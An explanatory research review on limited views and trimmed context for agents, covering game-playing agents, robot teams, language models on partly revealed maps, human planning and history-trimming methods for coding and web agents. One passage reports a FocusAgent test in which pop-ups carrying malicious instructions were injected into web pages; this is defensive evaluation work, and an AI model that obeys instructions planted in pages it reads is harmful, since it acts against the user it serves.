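The robots in the last section followed rules that engineers worked out in advance. Other agents learn by trial and error, and a narrow view can help them. Value loss is never negative under the best possible policies, but an agent with limited practice may not find those policies. If it sees everything, it may learn to rely on details that coincided with success during practice but are irrelevant elsewhere.

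### Cropped views in video games

Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, studied agents that learned simple video games from pictures of the screen. The usual picture shows a whole level from a fixed position. The researchers altered it in up to three ways, by centring it on the agent's character, rotating it so that the character always faced up, and cropping it to the character's surroundings.

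In their version of Zelda, the character had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies. The agents practised on five levels and then played 45 new ones. In Solarfox, the agents had to collect diamonds without hitting bullets or the edge of the map. Simple Zelda had no walls or enemies, but the key and door were always on the left in practice and on the right in the tests. The table gives the share of new levels that the agents won.

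| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole level, fixed | 0% | 0.4% | 49.0% |
| Rotated | 70.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Centred | 3.8% | 1.0% | 86.1% |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0% | 0.9% | 55.1% |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9% | 5.2% | 90.7% |
| Centred, rotated and cropped | 62.9% | 22.0% | 86.4% |

With the fixed view, the agents won 77% of their practice levels in Zelda but almost none of the new ones. In Simple Zelda, they won the practice levels by learning to go left, but lost every test. Cropping and rotation didn't prevent this at first, because the character's image turned with the rest of the picture and the agents used it to tell which way was left. The researchers had to replace the character with a plain square.

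Cropping makes whole levels harder to memorise and lets an agent apply what it learns to more situations. On the floor with 20 doors, what a robot learns from the two nearest doors applies to every arrangement of the other 18.

The benefit varied by game. In Zelda, cropping raised the success rate with the centred and rotated view from 0.9% to 22%. In Solarfox, centring alone produced most of the gain and cropping added little. Cropping may also have helped by magnifying the remaining area, since the network's input images had a fixed size.

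No view helped much in a fourth game, Boulderdash, where the agents won at most 1% of new levels. The character must collect ten diamonds before it can leave, but nothing on the screen shows how many it has. The agents saw only the last four frames, so they could not keep count, just as the robot in the T-shaped maze could not remember its sign. Ye and colleagues also expect cropping to fail when distant events matter, for example if an enemy out of view grows stronger until someone kills it.

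### Seeing less or being in the centre

A cropped view is also centred on the agent, so a fair test has to separate the effects of cropping and centring. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) did this in a room of 9 by 9 cells. Agents learned to pick up ten objects and to carry three of them to a bed, and were then tested on carrying the other seven there.

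Agents with a fixed view of the whole room succeeded 40% of the time. Agents with a view centred on themselves succeeded more often, at 60% when they saw only 5 by 5 cells and 64% when the view was large enough to always include the whole room. The difference between 60% and 64% was not statistically significant, so the researchers credited the gain to centring rather than to seeing less.

Centring the view on the agent helps because it makes similar situations look alike. The room allows 6,480 placements of the agent and the bed, but only 288 positions of the bed relative to the agent. With a fixed view, the network has to learn that "three cells to the right" means the same thing wherever the agent stands. In another control, making the agent visible behind the object it carried didn't help, so the fixed view's disadvantage didn't come from agents losing sight of themselves.

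In this room, the small view sometimes left the bed out of sight, and agents with that view took longer to train and succeeded in 93% of practice runs, compared with 99% for those with the fixed view. There was also less to gain from hiding things than in Zelda, probably because the objects were in new places each time and the room had no inner walls to memorise. However, the test could have missed a small benefit, because each group had only five trained agents and scores varied widely.

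Both studies are several years old and used small networks. Ye and colleagues suggested that a larger network might generalise better, so their figures are evidence of how limited practice misleads a learner, but they don't show how much a current system would gain from cropping.

### How far robots in a team need to see

Robots that share a floor also have to avoid one another. In *SCRIMP*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) trained robots to reach separate goals on a grid. A run succeeds only if every robot is on its goal within 256 steps. Their hardest test with different views put 128 robots on a 40-by-40 grid with obstacles in 30% of the cells. That leaves fewer than nine free cells per robot, so the robots often have to make way for one another.

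When each robot saw the 3 by 3 cells around it, 58% of runs succeeded. A view of 5 by 5 cells raised this to 72%, the highest rate of any view size. If each figure comes from 100 runs, as in the main tests, the gap is about twice what chance would typically produce. A wider view made little difference for teams of 16 or fewer robots, and it requires a larger network, which takes longer to train. Zhang and colleagues' networks of machines showed a similar trade-off.

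Each robot received a message from every other robot at every step, so it had information from beyond its own field of view. A network learned which messages to give weight to. Without the messages, smaller teams did about as well, but teams of 128 had a lower success rate than with any other version tested. In a team of that size, a robot in the full system could act on a summary of what the 127 others had seen one step earlier. The result supports a small field of view combined with good communication, which together cover much more than 3 by 3 cells.

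A central planner that knew every robot's position solved only 20% of the hardest problems within its five-minute limit, compared with 58% for Wang and colleagues' robots with the smallest view. The planner had too much to compute, because the number of possible joint moves grows exponentially with the number of robots.

A wider view can even make a large group unstable. In *CINOC*, Zanotta, Roy Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control quantities that spread through space, such as heat. In one task, agents moved along a line and pushed the quantity around them up or down to match a target pattern. Agents that saw the whole line did well in small groups, but with more than about 50 agents their errors grew and the system began to oscillate. Agents that saw only 10% to 20% of the line stayed stable.

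Zanotta and colleagues attribute this partly to the small network that all the agents shared, which lost local detail when it had to summarise the whole line, and partly to delay. If an agent reacts at once to a disturbance at the far end of the line, its correction takes time to spread there, and closer agents may already have dealt with the problem by then. If they have, the late correction becomes a new disturbance, and every agent that can see it reacts again.

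They recommend a view about as wide as the typical pattern in the system, such as a flame front, plus the distance effects travel during the period under control. This fits the proofs that distant influence takes time to arrive. But the agents shared a small network of fixed size, so the test doesn't show whether a larger network could have used the full view without oscillating.

### A sharp view with a coarse map

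A designer can also give an agent a detailed view of nearby cells and a coarse view of the rest. A full map of a floor with 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 entries. A detailed view of the nearest 11 by 11 cells has 121 entries, and a coarse map that gives the share of blocked cells in each 10 by 10 block has 100. The two views together have 221 entries, about 2% of the full map.

A coarse map may leave out what the robot needs. An unbroken wall across a block fills ten cells, so the map shows the block as 10% blocked. A wall with a one-cell gap fills nine, and if a crate stands elsewhere in the block, the map also shows 10%, so the robot can't tell whether it can get through. A map with the same blocks could solve this by recording whether the robot can cross each one from north to south and from east to west, which would take 200 yes-or-no entries instead of the original 100 entries.

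Wang and colleagues gave their robots a summary of this kind. For each cell in view, four entries showed which moves would bring the robot closer to its goal. If the entries account for routes around obstacles, someone has to compute them from a map of the whole floor, but the robot needs only the resulting directions.

Designers have used the same combination for larger tasks. Ye and colleagues note that AlphaStar, a program that played the strategy game StarCraft II, received a small map of the whole game along with data on individual objects. *Enhancing Aerial Vision-Language Navigation with Map Grounding and History Awareness* describes drones that follow instructions in a city, where the landmark in an instruction is often out of sight at the start. The drones use models that take in text and images, and the input alternates between first-person pictures from 16 steps and snapshots of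 a map of the wider area. Training with this longer history improved navigation.

### Language models on a partly revealed map

A language model has learned from a vast amount of text before it sees a maze, so it doesn't depend on five practice levels. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) tested nine models, none newer than 2025, on maps of 19 by 21 cells drawn in text characters. Each move reveals the 5 by 5 cells around the robot, and revealed cells stay on the map. At each step the model receives the map, the goal's position and the last move, and must reply with a direction. It can't write code or use other tools.

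The table shows the average number of steps in successful runs when the prompt included five example moves. Where some runs failed, the table also gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Model | Easy layout (shortest route 26) | Medium layout (25) | Hard layout (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 | 46 | 40 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28 | Never succeeded | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 160 (31%) | 183 (8%) | 123 (54%) |
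| Random moves | 282 (8%) | 316 (3%) | 283 (8%) |

The medium layout has side pockets that look promising in a 5 by 5 view but lead nowhere. GPT-5 took 19 steps more than the shortest route there. Some of these may have been unavoidable, because finding the shortest route requires the whole map, and even a perfect planner with the same small view might have to enter some of the pockets. Sandfuchs and colleagues deliberately left out such a planner, so their results don't separate the extra steps caused by the limited view from those caused by poor choices. With the same view but no examples in the prompt, GPT-5 took 48 steps, so poor choices caused at least some of the loss.

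The weaker models had problems that a wider view would not have solved. Most of the models with publicly available weights walked into walls, even though adjacent cells were always in view. Many favoured moving up and to the right. When asked to explore the hard layout without being given examples, Llama-3.3-70B revealed only 16% of the map, while random moves revealed 36%.

Some models got stuck in a corner and looped for tens of steps, sometimes more than 100. If a loop reveals no new cells, the map looks the same each time the robot returns, and a model with no other record of the past tends to repeat its choice. But a longer record may not have helped. The researchers had shortened the history to the current and previous maps because longer histories distracted the models and led to more loops.

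*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used fully visible grids, partly because even leading models had done poorly in partly visible ones and retraced their steps needlessly. According to *State Design Matters* (2026), how the state is presented affects performance separately from what information it contains. Models did better when they had to construct a spatial description themselves, and the benefit came from constructing it, not from the information in it. The agents' success in Hill and colleagues' room also depended on how they saw it, even when all of it was in view.

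### When the model has seen it but can't use it

Sandfuchs and colleagues' simulator kept the map up to date. *Beyond the Current Observation* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) introduced RNG-Bench, a set of two games in which the model has to do this itself. In one, the model looks for matching pairs by turning over two cards at a time, and cards that don't match go face down again. In the other, it walks through a maze with only a first-person view and has to work out the layout and its own position.

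In both games, the model's earlier observations stay in its context window, the limited amount of text and images it can take in at once. The hardest versions fill it with about 128,000 tokens (pieces of text or image) and 350 images. The table shows results for five models on a 10-by-10 card board and in 13-by-13-cell mazes, where the best route takes 60 steps on average. The overall maze score combines success, efficiency and the share of the maze explored.

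| Model | Pairs matched | Mazes solved | Overall maze score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 50% | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 20% | 30.5 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 43.2% | 20% | 21.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.0% | 10% | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.3% | 0% | 10.5 |

Every maze success rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests each model attempted only a few mazes, so small differences between models mean little. The leading companies have since released newer models.

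To find out why the models failed, the researchers repeated the games with the hidden information in the prompt at every step. For the maze, this was a small map. They then calculated:

memory gap = (1 − score without the information / score with it) × 100%

A model that scores 30 without the map and 50 with it has a memory gap of 40%. The measured gaps were 31% to 41% in the maze and 46% to 51% in matching pairs. Ding and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from forgetting rather than bad decisions. This is clearest in matching pairs, where the model only has to recall which card was where. In the maze, a map also saves the model the work of turning first-person pictures into a layout, so some of the gap may come from failing to work out the layout rather than forgetting it.

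Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, at first matched no pairs and solved no mazes. After training on examples of perfect play and successful games by other models, it matched 29.5% of pairs and solved 10% of mazes, on boards and mazes larger than any in its training. A model may therefore use less of the past than its context window holds.

### How people simplify a maze

People also leave things out when they plan, even when everything is in plain sight. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, suggest that they choose what to leave out by weighing its benefit against the effort of keeping it in mind. Their formula is:

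value of a simplified picture = value of the plan it yields − cost of holding it

A person plans with the simplified picture but carries out the plan in the real world, so the first term depends on what happens there. In the basic version, the cost is one unit per item in the picture.

Suppose a maze has three routes to the goal, which take 8, 10 and 12 steps. Obstacle A blocks the 8-step route halfway along, obstacle B blocks the 10-step route halfway along, and obstacle C stands in a corner that none of the routes passes. Anyone who runs into an unexpected obstacle looks at the maze again, walks back and takes the 12-step route. If keeping an obstacle in mind costs as much as one step, the choices compare as follows:

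| Obstacles in mind | Planned route | Steps actually taken | Cost of holding | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 steps | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A | 10 steps | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| B | 8 steps | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| A and B | 12 steps | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| A, B and C | 12 steps | 12 | 3 | 15 |

The best mental picture contains A and B but not C. A picture with only A gives a worse result than an empty one, because the person then takes another blocked route. The value of noticing something can therefore depend on what else the person notices. If keeping an obstacle in mind counted as more than four steps, the best choice would be to ignore them all and walk into A.

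Obstacle B also shows why people can't attend only to what lies along their route. The person takes the 12-step route and never goes near B, but needs to know about B to choose that route.

Ho and colleagues tested the formula with mazes on a screen. In their first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes, each with seven movable obstacles and fixed walls in the centre. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula predicted they would include. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the predicted chance of inclusion. The pattern was similar when the obstacles disappeared before people began to move, which made them plan the whole route first.

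Such ratings depend on people's own account of what they noticed, so the researchers also tested memory directly. They designed new mazes with obstacles like B, which matter for planning but lie far from the best route. After each maze, 78 people saw two possible obstacles and had to say which one had been there. The formula predicted how often they were right and how confident they were. It also explained part of the results that ten other predictors, including ones based on step-by-step search and visual features, could not. Removing it from a combined statistical model worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor.

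The experiments by Ho and colleagues support the claim that people's attention and memory vary in the direction the formula predicts. This is weaker than their description of people as balancing simplicity and usefulness optimally. With seven obstacles, a person could form 128 different pictures, depending on which obstacles they include, and working out the best plan for each would take far more effort than planning once with all seven. People must therefore use some shortcut to find a good simplified picture, and Ho and colleagues leave identifying it to later research.

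### Drivers who overlook ice

A habit of attention that works in one place can fail in another. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, 2025) give the example of a driver from southern California who has rarely needed to look out for ice. They added such habits to Ho and colleagues' formula as a bonus or penalty for attending to certain kinds of object, and tested the modified formula on simulated drivers.

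In the simplest test, a car crosses a grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. On ice, the car slips to one side with probability 0.4. If it is equally likely to slip either way and a parked car stands on one side of the patch, crossing the ice carries a 20% chance of a crash. A crash means losing 100 points and missing the 100-point reward, so the average loss is 40 points. If the obstacle is a cone, the average loss is only 2 points.

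A driver whose habit of ignoring ice was worth 10 points would still notice the patch beside the parked car but not the one beside the cone. If the habit were worth 100 points, the driver would overlook both. The simulated drivers behaved much like this. With a penalty of 10, they drove over one of two patches, and with a penalty of 100, they drove over both and risked hitting the parked cars.

Banerjee and colleagues then tried to infer drivers' habits from their routes. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and recorded 125 trips by each. The estimates were more accurate for cones than for parked cars. Overlooking a parked car is so dangerous that most drivers attend to it whatever their habits, so it is hard to tell from their routes who tends to ignore parked cars. The most dangerous habits of inattention are therefore hard to detect from ordinary driving. The researchers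 also applied the method to simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, but they did not test it on human drivers.

### What toy environments cannot show

The designer of a small environment decides how often something outside the agent's view matters. Suppose cropping the view raises an agent's success from 60% to 80% on levels where everything relevant is nearby, but lowers it from 60% to 20% on levels where something distant matters. Cropping then helps on average if something distant matters in fewer than a third of the levels, and harms if it matters in more than a third. A test can measure both effects, but we can't infer from its mix of levels how often something distant will matter when the agent is in use.

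These environments also remove difficulties that real agents face. Sandfuchs and colleagues told the models exactly where the robot was, whereas a real robot has to estimate its position. In Wang and colleagues' grid, obstacles blocked the robots' movement but not their sight. Ho and colleagues' participants could survey every obstacle before deciding which to ignore, but nobody can survey a whole city or a large software project first.

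Mistakes do little harm in most of these tests. In Sandfuchs and colleagues' grid, for example, a robot that walks into a wall stays where it is and tries again. An average success rate from such runs can't support the worst-case guarantees that engineers want for robots among people, especially when the average covers only about a dozen attempts.

The agents in these tests also had their instructions throughout. Sandfuchs and colleagues' prompt repeated the goal and the rule against walking into walls at every step. A model could still break the rule, but not because the rule had dropped out of its context, as can happen when an agent's history is trimmed.

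## Experiments with language-model agents that read less

In most of the tests in the last section, the researchers decided what the agent saw at each step. A language-model agent that repairs software or fills in forms gathers most of what it reads itself. It writes a command, such as one to open a file, a program runs it, and the result is added to the history that the model reads before writing its next command. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that these results, which researchers call observations, made up about 84% of the text in an average turn of one coding agent.

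Because the model rereads its history at every turn, the total number of tokens it reads grows much faster than the history does. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 1.28 million tokens over 50 turns. An agent that keeps only the last five turns reads 240,000 over the same run.

A designer can reduce how much an agent reads by showing it only part of each new observation, hiding old observations, or replacing older history with a summary. Researchers testing these methods usually leave the task instructions in place, so their agents can lose facts about the task but not the rules for doing it.

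### Part of a file

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 real bug reports from Python projects. A repair counted as a success if the program then passed all its tests. The agent saw up to 100 lines of a file at a time, with a note of how many lines lay above and below, and could scroll or jump to any other line.

The agent fixed 18.0% of the bugs with the 100-line view, 14.3% with a 30-line view and 12.7% when it saw whole files. It fixed 16 more bugs with the 100-line view than with whole files, a little under twice the difference that chance would typically produce. Each run also stopped once it had cost $4, so reading whole files may have left the agent with fewer steps.

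A small view helps only if the agent can easily move it to the right place. When a search command showed its results one at a time, the agent tended to page through every match, and it fixed 12.0% of the bugs. With no special search command, it fixed 15.7%. It fixed 18.0% with a search command that listed all the matches briefly and prompted it to narrow the search if there were more than 50.

### Part of a web page

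A web page can run to tens of thousands of tokens, even as an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of its headings, buttons and fields. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to filter this outline. The small model read the task and the outline's numbered lines, then listed the lines worth keeping. A larger model chose the next action from the shortened outline.

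The experiments compared this filter with simpler methods. One kept only the first 5,000 tokens of the page. Another, called BM25, divided the page into chunks and kept the ten that best matched the words in the task and the agent's earlier actions. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 on 330 runs of routine office tasks.

| What the agent saw | Page text removed | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
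| Whole page | 0% | 53.6% | $55.60 |
| First 5,000 tokens | 44% | 44.5% | $28.30 |
| BM25, chunks of 200 tokens | 56% | 45.8% | $23.30 |
| BM25, chunks of 400 tokens | 32% | 53.3% | $34.30 |
| FocusAgent, GPT-5-mini as filter | 61% | 53.2% | $38.10 |

Each success rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the three rates above 53% are effectively equal. BM25 with large chunks reached that level at the lowest cost. FocusAgent removed almost twice as much text, but its filter first had to read the whole page, which accounted for $11.40 of FocusAgent's cost. With FocusAgent, though, the designer doesn't have to find the right chunk size, which matters because BM25 with small chunks discarded parts of the page that the agent needed but the task didn't mention.

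On 381 tasks from a second benchmark, the agent completed 36.5% with whole pages, 39.6% with FocusAgent and 29.1% when it saw only the first 5,000 tokens.

The agent's performance also depended on the filter's instructions. On 114 discussion-site tasks, the agent completed 52.6% when the filter was told to keep lines it was unsure about, 47.8% when it was told to discard irrelevant lines without hesitation, and 39.5% when it was just asked for the relevant lines. The agent did worst with the third instruction even though the filter removed less text than with the second, so the amount of text removed doesn't reliably indicate how much filtering hurts performance.

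In another test, the researchers added pop-ups containing malicious instructions. With the filter and a warning about attacks, the agent almost never followed these instructions, but it completed only 2% of its tasks, compared with 52% without pop-ups. The filter had removed the whole pop-up from the agent's view, including the close button, but the pop-up still blocked the page.

### Part of a tool's output

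A coding agent can also read a tool's output in full once and keep only the useful lines for later turns. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Pruner Pro*, trained a small network to choose these lines from the internal signals a model produces as it reads. They compared it with three other pruning methods on 500 software repairs, using two open-weight models.

| Pruning method | MiMo-V2-Flash: solved | Change in input tokens | Qwen3-Coder-Next: solved | Change in input tokens |
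|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | – | 341 | – |
| LongCodeZip | 344 | +6.6% | 288 | −11.1% |
| Retrieval | 338 | +14.1% | 330 | −9.5% |
| SWE-Pruner | 347 | +14.9% | 320 | −8.0% |
| SWE-Pruner Pro | 345 | +7.4% | 335 | −13.5% |

With every method, one model solved more tasks and the other solved fewer. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the drop from 341 to 288 solved tasks is too large for that.

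Pruning with SWE-Pruner Pro made the MiMo-V2-Flash agent read more in total. Its average call to the model was 9% shorter, but it made 18% more calls. The researchers don't explain the extra calls. The agent may have had to reopen files after pruning removed lines it needed, or it may have kept working on problems it would otherwise have abandoned.

Pruning worked better when the agent only had to answer questions about code. On one set of 260 questions, SWE-Pruner Pro cut Qwen3-Coder-Next's token use by 39%, and the average grade for the model's answers rose from 7.60 to 7.84 out of 10. Pruning may do more harm in repairs because the agent has to change exact lines.

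### Hiding old observations

Yang and colleagues also varied how much of the history they gave their agent. It fixed 18.0% of the bugs when they reduced all but the last five observations to one line each, and 15.0% when they gave it the full history.

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared two ways of shortening an agent's history on 500 software repair tasks. Observation masking kept the last ten observations and replaced older ones with a short placeholder, but left the agent's reasoning and commands in place. The other method waited until 31 turns had built up, then had a language model summarise the oldest 21. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

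| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

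Masking cut the cost by about half in four of the five cases. The only statistically significant changes in success rate were in the last row, where it fell 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries. Trimming could also have lowered success in the other rows, since each success rate is uncertain by about 4 points either way.

Summaries were no more reliable than masking, although they keep some information from every turn. They also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that the summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7% of the total cost.

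Even with masking, a long enough run will fill the context window, because the agent's reasoning and commands stay in the history. The researchers therefore tried masking throughout and summarising only after a longer build-up of 53 turns. On 50 tasks, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone.

The right window also depends on the software around the model. A window of ten observations worked well in SWE-agent, but performance fell sharply with the same window in another system, OpenHands. When the window was increased to 58, masking again matched summaries. One likely reason is that OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, where they take up space in the window, while SWE-agent removes them.

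### The last five tool results

*Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026) reports how agents failed as well as how often. GPT-5 had to enter 50 hotel receipts into Microsoft's accounting software, splitting each into 4 to 23 lines. A receipt counted as complete only if the amount left to enter was exactly zero. The table combines five runs of all 50 receipts, but gives tokens and hours as averages per run.

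| History kept | Receipts completed | Tokens | Hours | Errors from out-of-date values | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71.0% | 1.48 million | 14.6 | 34 | 9 |
| Last five tool results | 79.0% | 0.54 million | 5.4 | 6 | 18 |
| Last five and a summary | 91.6% | 0.55 million | 5.8 | 4 | 3 |

With the full history, the agent's context held many old copies of the same form. In one example, the first copy showed a room charge of $180. Several steps later, after the form had changed, the agent went back to this copy and entered the room charge a second time.

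Keeping only five results prevented most of these errors but caused a new kind. In another run, the form showed $240 left to enter, and the agent added $45 for parking. The result containing the $240 then dropped out of its window, and the agent submitted the form with $195 missing, although it could have read the balance again first. The error was truncation, since the agent acted as if nothing outside its window remained to be done.

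Summarising only the three most recently removed messages worked about as well as summarising every removed message, which let the agent complete 92.0% of receipts. Without a summary, the agent completed 74.0% when it kept the last three results and 80.0% when it kept the last ten. Doubling the window from five results to ten gained only one point.

The three methods ranked in the same order for travel, meal and gift receipts. The order also held for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 88.0% of the hotel receipts with the full history, 92.0% with five results, and 94.5% with five results and a summary. All these tasks involve forms in the same software, and Lodha and colleagues limit their claims to work of this kind.

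### Why less text can help

The hotel receipts show one reason why removing text can improve decisions. An agent that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule would ignore an old balance once a newer one had replaced it, and could never do worse with more information. A language model has to work out from the text which balance is current, and it sometimes picks the wrong one.

One test in *State Design Matters* uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. The best move depends only on where the disks are now, so knowing the earlier moves doesn't help in choosing the next one. Eight models, ranging from small to large, played with either the full history or a summary of at most 25 tokens, which the model itself updated after each move. Seven scored higher with the summary. DeepSeek-R1-14B's score, for example, rose from 0.46 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to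 1.

In a smaller follow-up, the researchers also supplied a perfect summary taken directly from the game. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the full history, 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with the perfect one. Replacing the history with a summary helped, but mistakes in the model's own summaries reduced the gain. One very small model failed completely even with the perfect summary, so a correct description of the state isn't enough if the model can't use it.

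Results were mixed in a game where the agent had to collect a message and avoid an enemy. Some summaries included the presence of nearby characters but not their distance from the agent. In a task that involved opening doors, a summary lowered one model's score from 0.80 to 0.40. Some summaries also included the false claim that the agent had picked up an object, and the agent then stopped early.

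The second reason is that models use long inputs unevenly. They may overlook a fact in the middle of a long text, and their answers often get worse as the text grows, even when it fits in the context window. Researchers call this decline "context rot". Ding and colleagues saw something similar in their card and maze games, where models failed to use observations that were still in their input.

### Tasks that need every line

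How long an input can be before a model struggles depends on the task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave GPT-5 texts of between about 8,000 and a million tokens. GPT-5 reliably found a single phrase in a long text. It had more trouble with OOLONG, where it had to classify nearly every entry in a list and answer a question about the totals. It failed at even shorter lengths on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries, and a list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs.

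The researchers also tested an agent that summarised what it had read whenever its context filled up, and a method of their own, described below. The table gives scores out of 100. In the search task, the answers to the questions lie in a few of 1,000 documents.

| Task | Input tokens | GPT-5 reads everything | GPT-5 with summaries | Recursive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 6–11 million | Input does not fit | 70.5 | 91.3 |
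| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

Information lost in summaries can't explain why the summarising agent's score fell from 70.5 to 0.1, because GPT-5 also scored 0.1 with the whole list in view. On OOLONG, which also needs nearly every line, the agent did about as well with summaries as without them. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries, so the search result may understate what good summaries can do.

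The recursive method keeps the text in a programming environment, outside the model's context. The model writes code to search the text, split it and send pieces to a smaller model, and the program combines the answers. Each call uses a small context window, but together the calls can cover the whole text. The method can therefore succeed on OOLONG-Pairs, where reading everything at once and summarising both fail.

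The method costs $0.33 per OOLONG-Pairs task, compared with $0.13 for summarising, and $0.99 per search task, compared with $0.57. When *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated some of these experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, the models sometimes made unnecessary calls that greatly increased delay and token use. Zhang and colleagues found that letting the smaller calls make further calls helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs but lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG from 48 to 26, because the model's programming errors spread from call to call.

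Pruning can also be safe on a task that needs every line, if the agent uses each line before losing it. Wang and colleagues gave agents access to a command line and tested them on OOLONG questions. With SWE-Pruner Pro, MiMo-V2-Flash's accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.6% while its token use fell by 30%. Qwen3-Coder-Next's accuracy fell slightly, from 81.7% to 80.3%.

### Costs that token counts miss

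A shorter history doesn't always save time or money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 39% fewer tokens on the hotel receipts when it kept only five results, but the run took 10.7 hours instead of 6.2. Lodha and colleagues don't explain the difference.

One possible cause is the cache, where a model's server stores its calculations for text it has already processed. At the next turn, the server then needs to process only the new text. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SmoothAgent* that changing earlier text makes the stored calculations after that point unusable, so the server must process the changed history again, which delays the next reply. They reduced this delay by a factor of up to 11.9 by preparing the shortened history in the background before the agent needed it.

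The cache also affects the price. According to Lindenbauer and colleagues, some companies charge up to ten times less for cached text. Suppose an agent's history contains 98,000 cached tokens and 2,000 new ones. If cached tokens are a tenth of the price, this history costs as much as 11,800 new tokens. If the agent replaces it with 15,000 tokens of rewritten text, the next call costs more, even though the input is 85% shorter. The saving comes later, once the rewritten text is in the cache. Changing the history at every turn delays that saving, as does rewriting a summary after every step. In *State Design Matters*, writing the summaries used more tokens in total than the summaries saved.

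### Weaker and stronger models

If trimming helps mainly because models handle long inputs badly, better models should gain less from it. The web-page tests fit this pattern. With GPT-4.1-mini as the filter, Qwen3-235B's success on the office tasks rose from 27.0% to 33.9%, GPT-4.1's fell from 53.6% to 51.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 56.7% to 52.7%. Most of Claude's failures occurred because the filter had removed something Claude needed to understand the page. Kerboua and colleagues also cite research in which smaller models did better with compact pages, while stronger models could gain from the full page code, especially with more time to reason.

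The hotel receipts are a partial exception, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are stronger than any model in the web-page tests and both gained from trimming. Sonnet gained less, but it had less room to improve. None of these experiments used a model from the second half of 2026, so they don't show whether the strongest current models still do better with less text. Even if a model reads long inputs perfectly, trimming them can still reduce costs.

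### When trimming does little harm

The number of facts an agent needs for its next decision predicts the effect of trimming its input better than the input's length does. A search question may depend on three documents out of 1,000, and a software repair on a few functions in a large project. A method that finds those documents or functions can ignore the rest, but one that cuts by position, such as keeping the top of a page, may remove what the agent needs.

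Old observations are safest to remove when newer ones replace them. An accounting form shows its current contents each time the agent opens it, just as the arrangement of disks in the Tower of Hanoi contains everything the player needs. But removing old observations can lose a running total that appears nowhere else, or a record of which repairs have failed. A short note can preserve this information if whoever designs the summary knows it matters.

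Trimming is also less risky when the agent can get the text back. Pan and colleagues distinguish summarising, which loses details, from offloading, which moves the full text to a file and leaves a pointer to it in the context. An agent with a pointer can retrieve text that it should have kept by taking another step, as long as it realises it needs it. The agent that submitted its receipt with $195 missing could have checked the balance but did not.

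## Experiments on whether standing rules survive a shortened history

The trimming methods in the last section, such as observation masking, leave the agent's instructions in place. Compaction often doesn't, because it replaces the earlier history, including the user's messages, with a summary. A standing rule from one of those messages stays in context only if the summary repeats it. Three studies from 2026 measured how often rules survive and what agents do when a rule is lost.

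### How compaction works

Most popular coding agents use much the same procedure, which Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, set out in detail:

1. Before each call to the language model, the agent compares the length of its history with a threshold somewhat below the size of the context window.
2. If the history is too long, the agent sends it to a model with a fixed request for a summary.
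3. The summary replaces the history, and the agent carries on from there.
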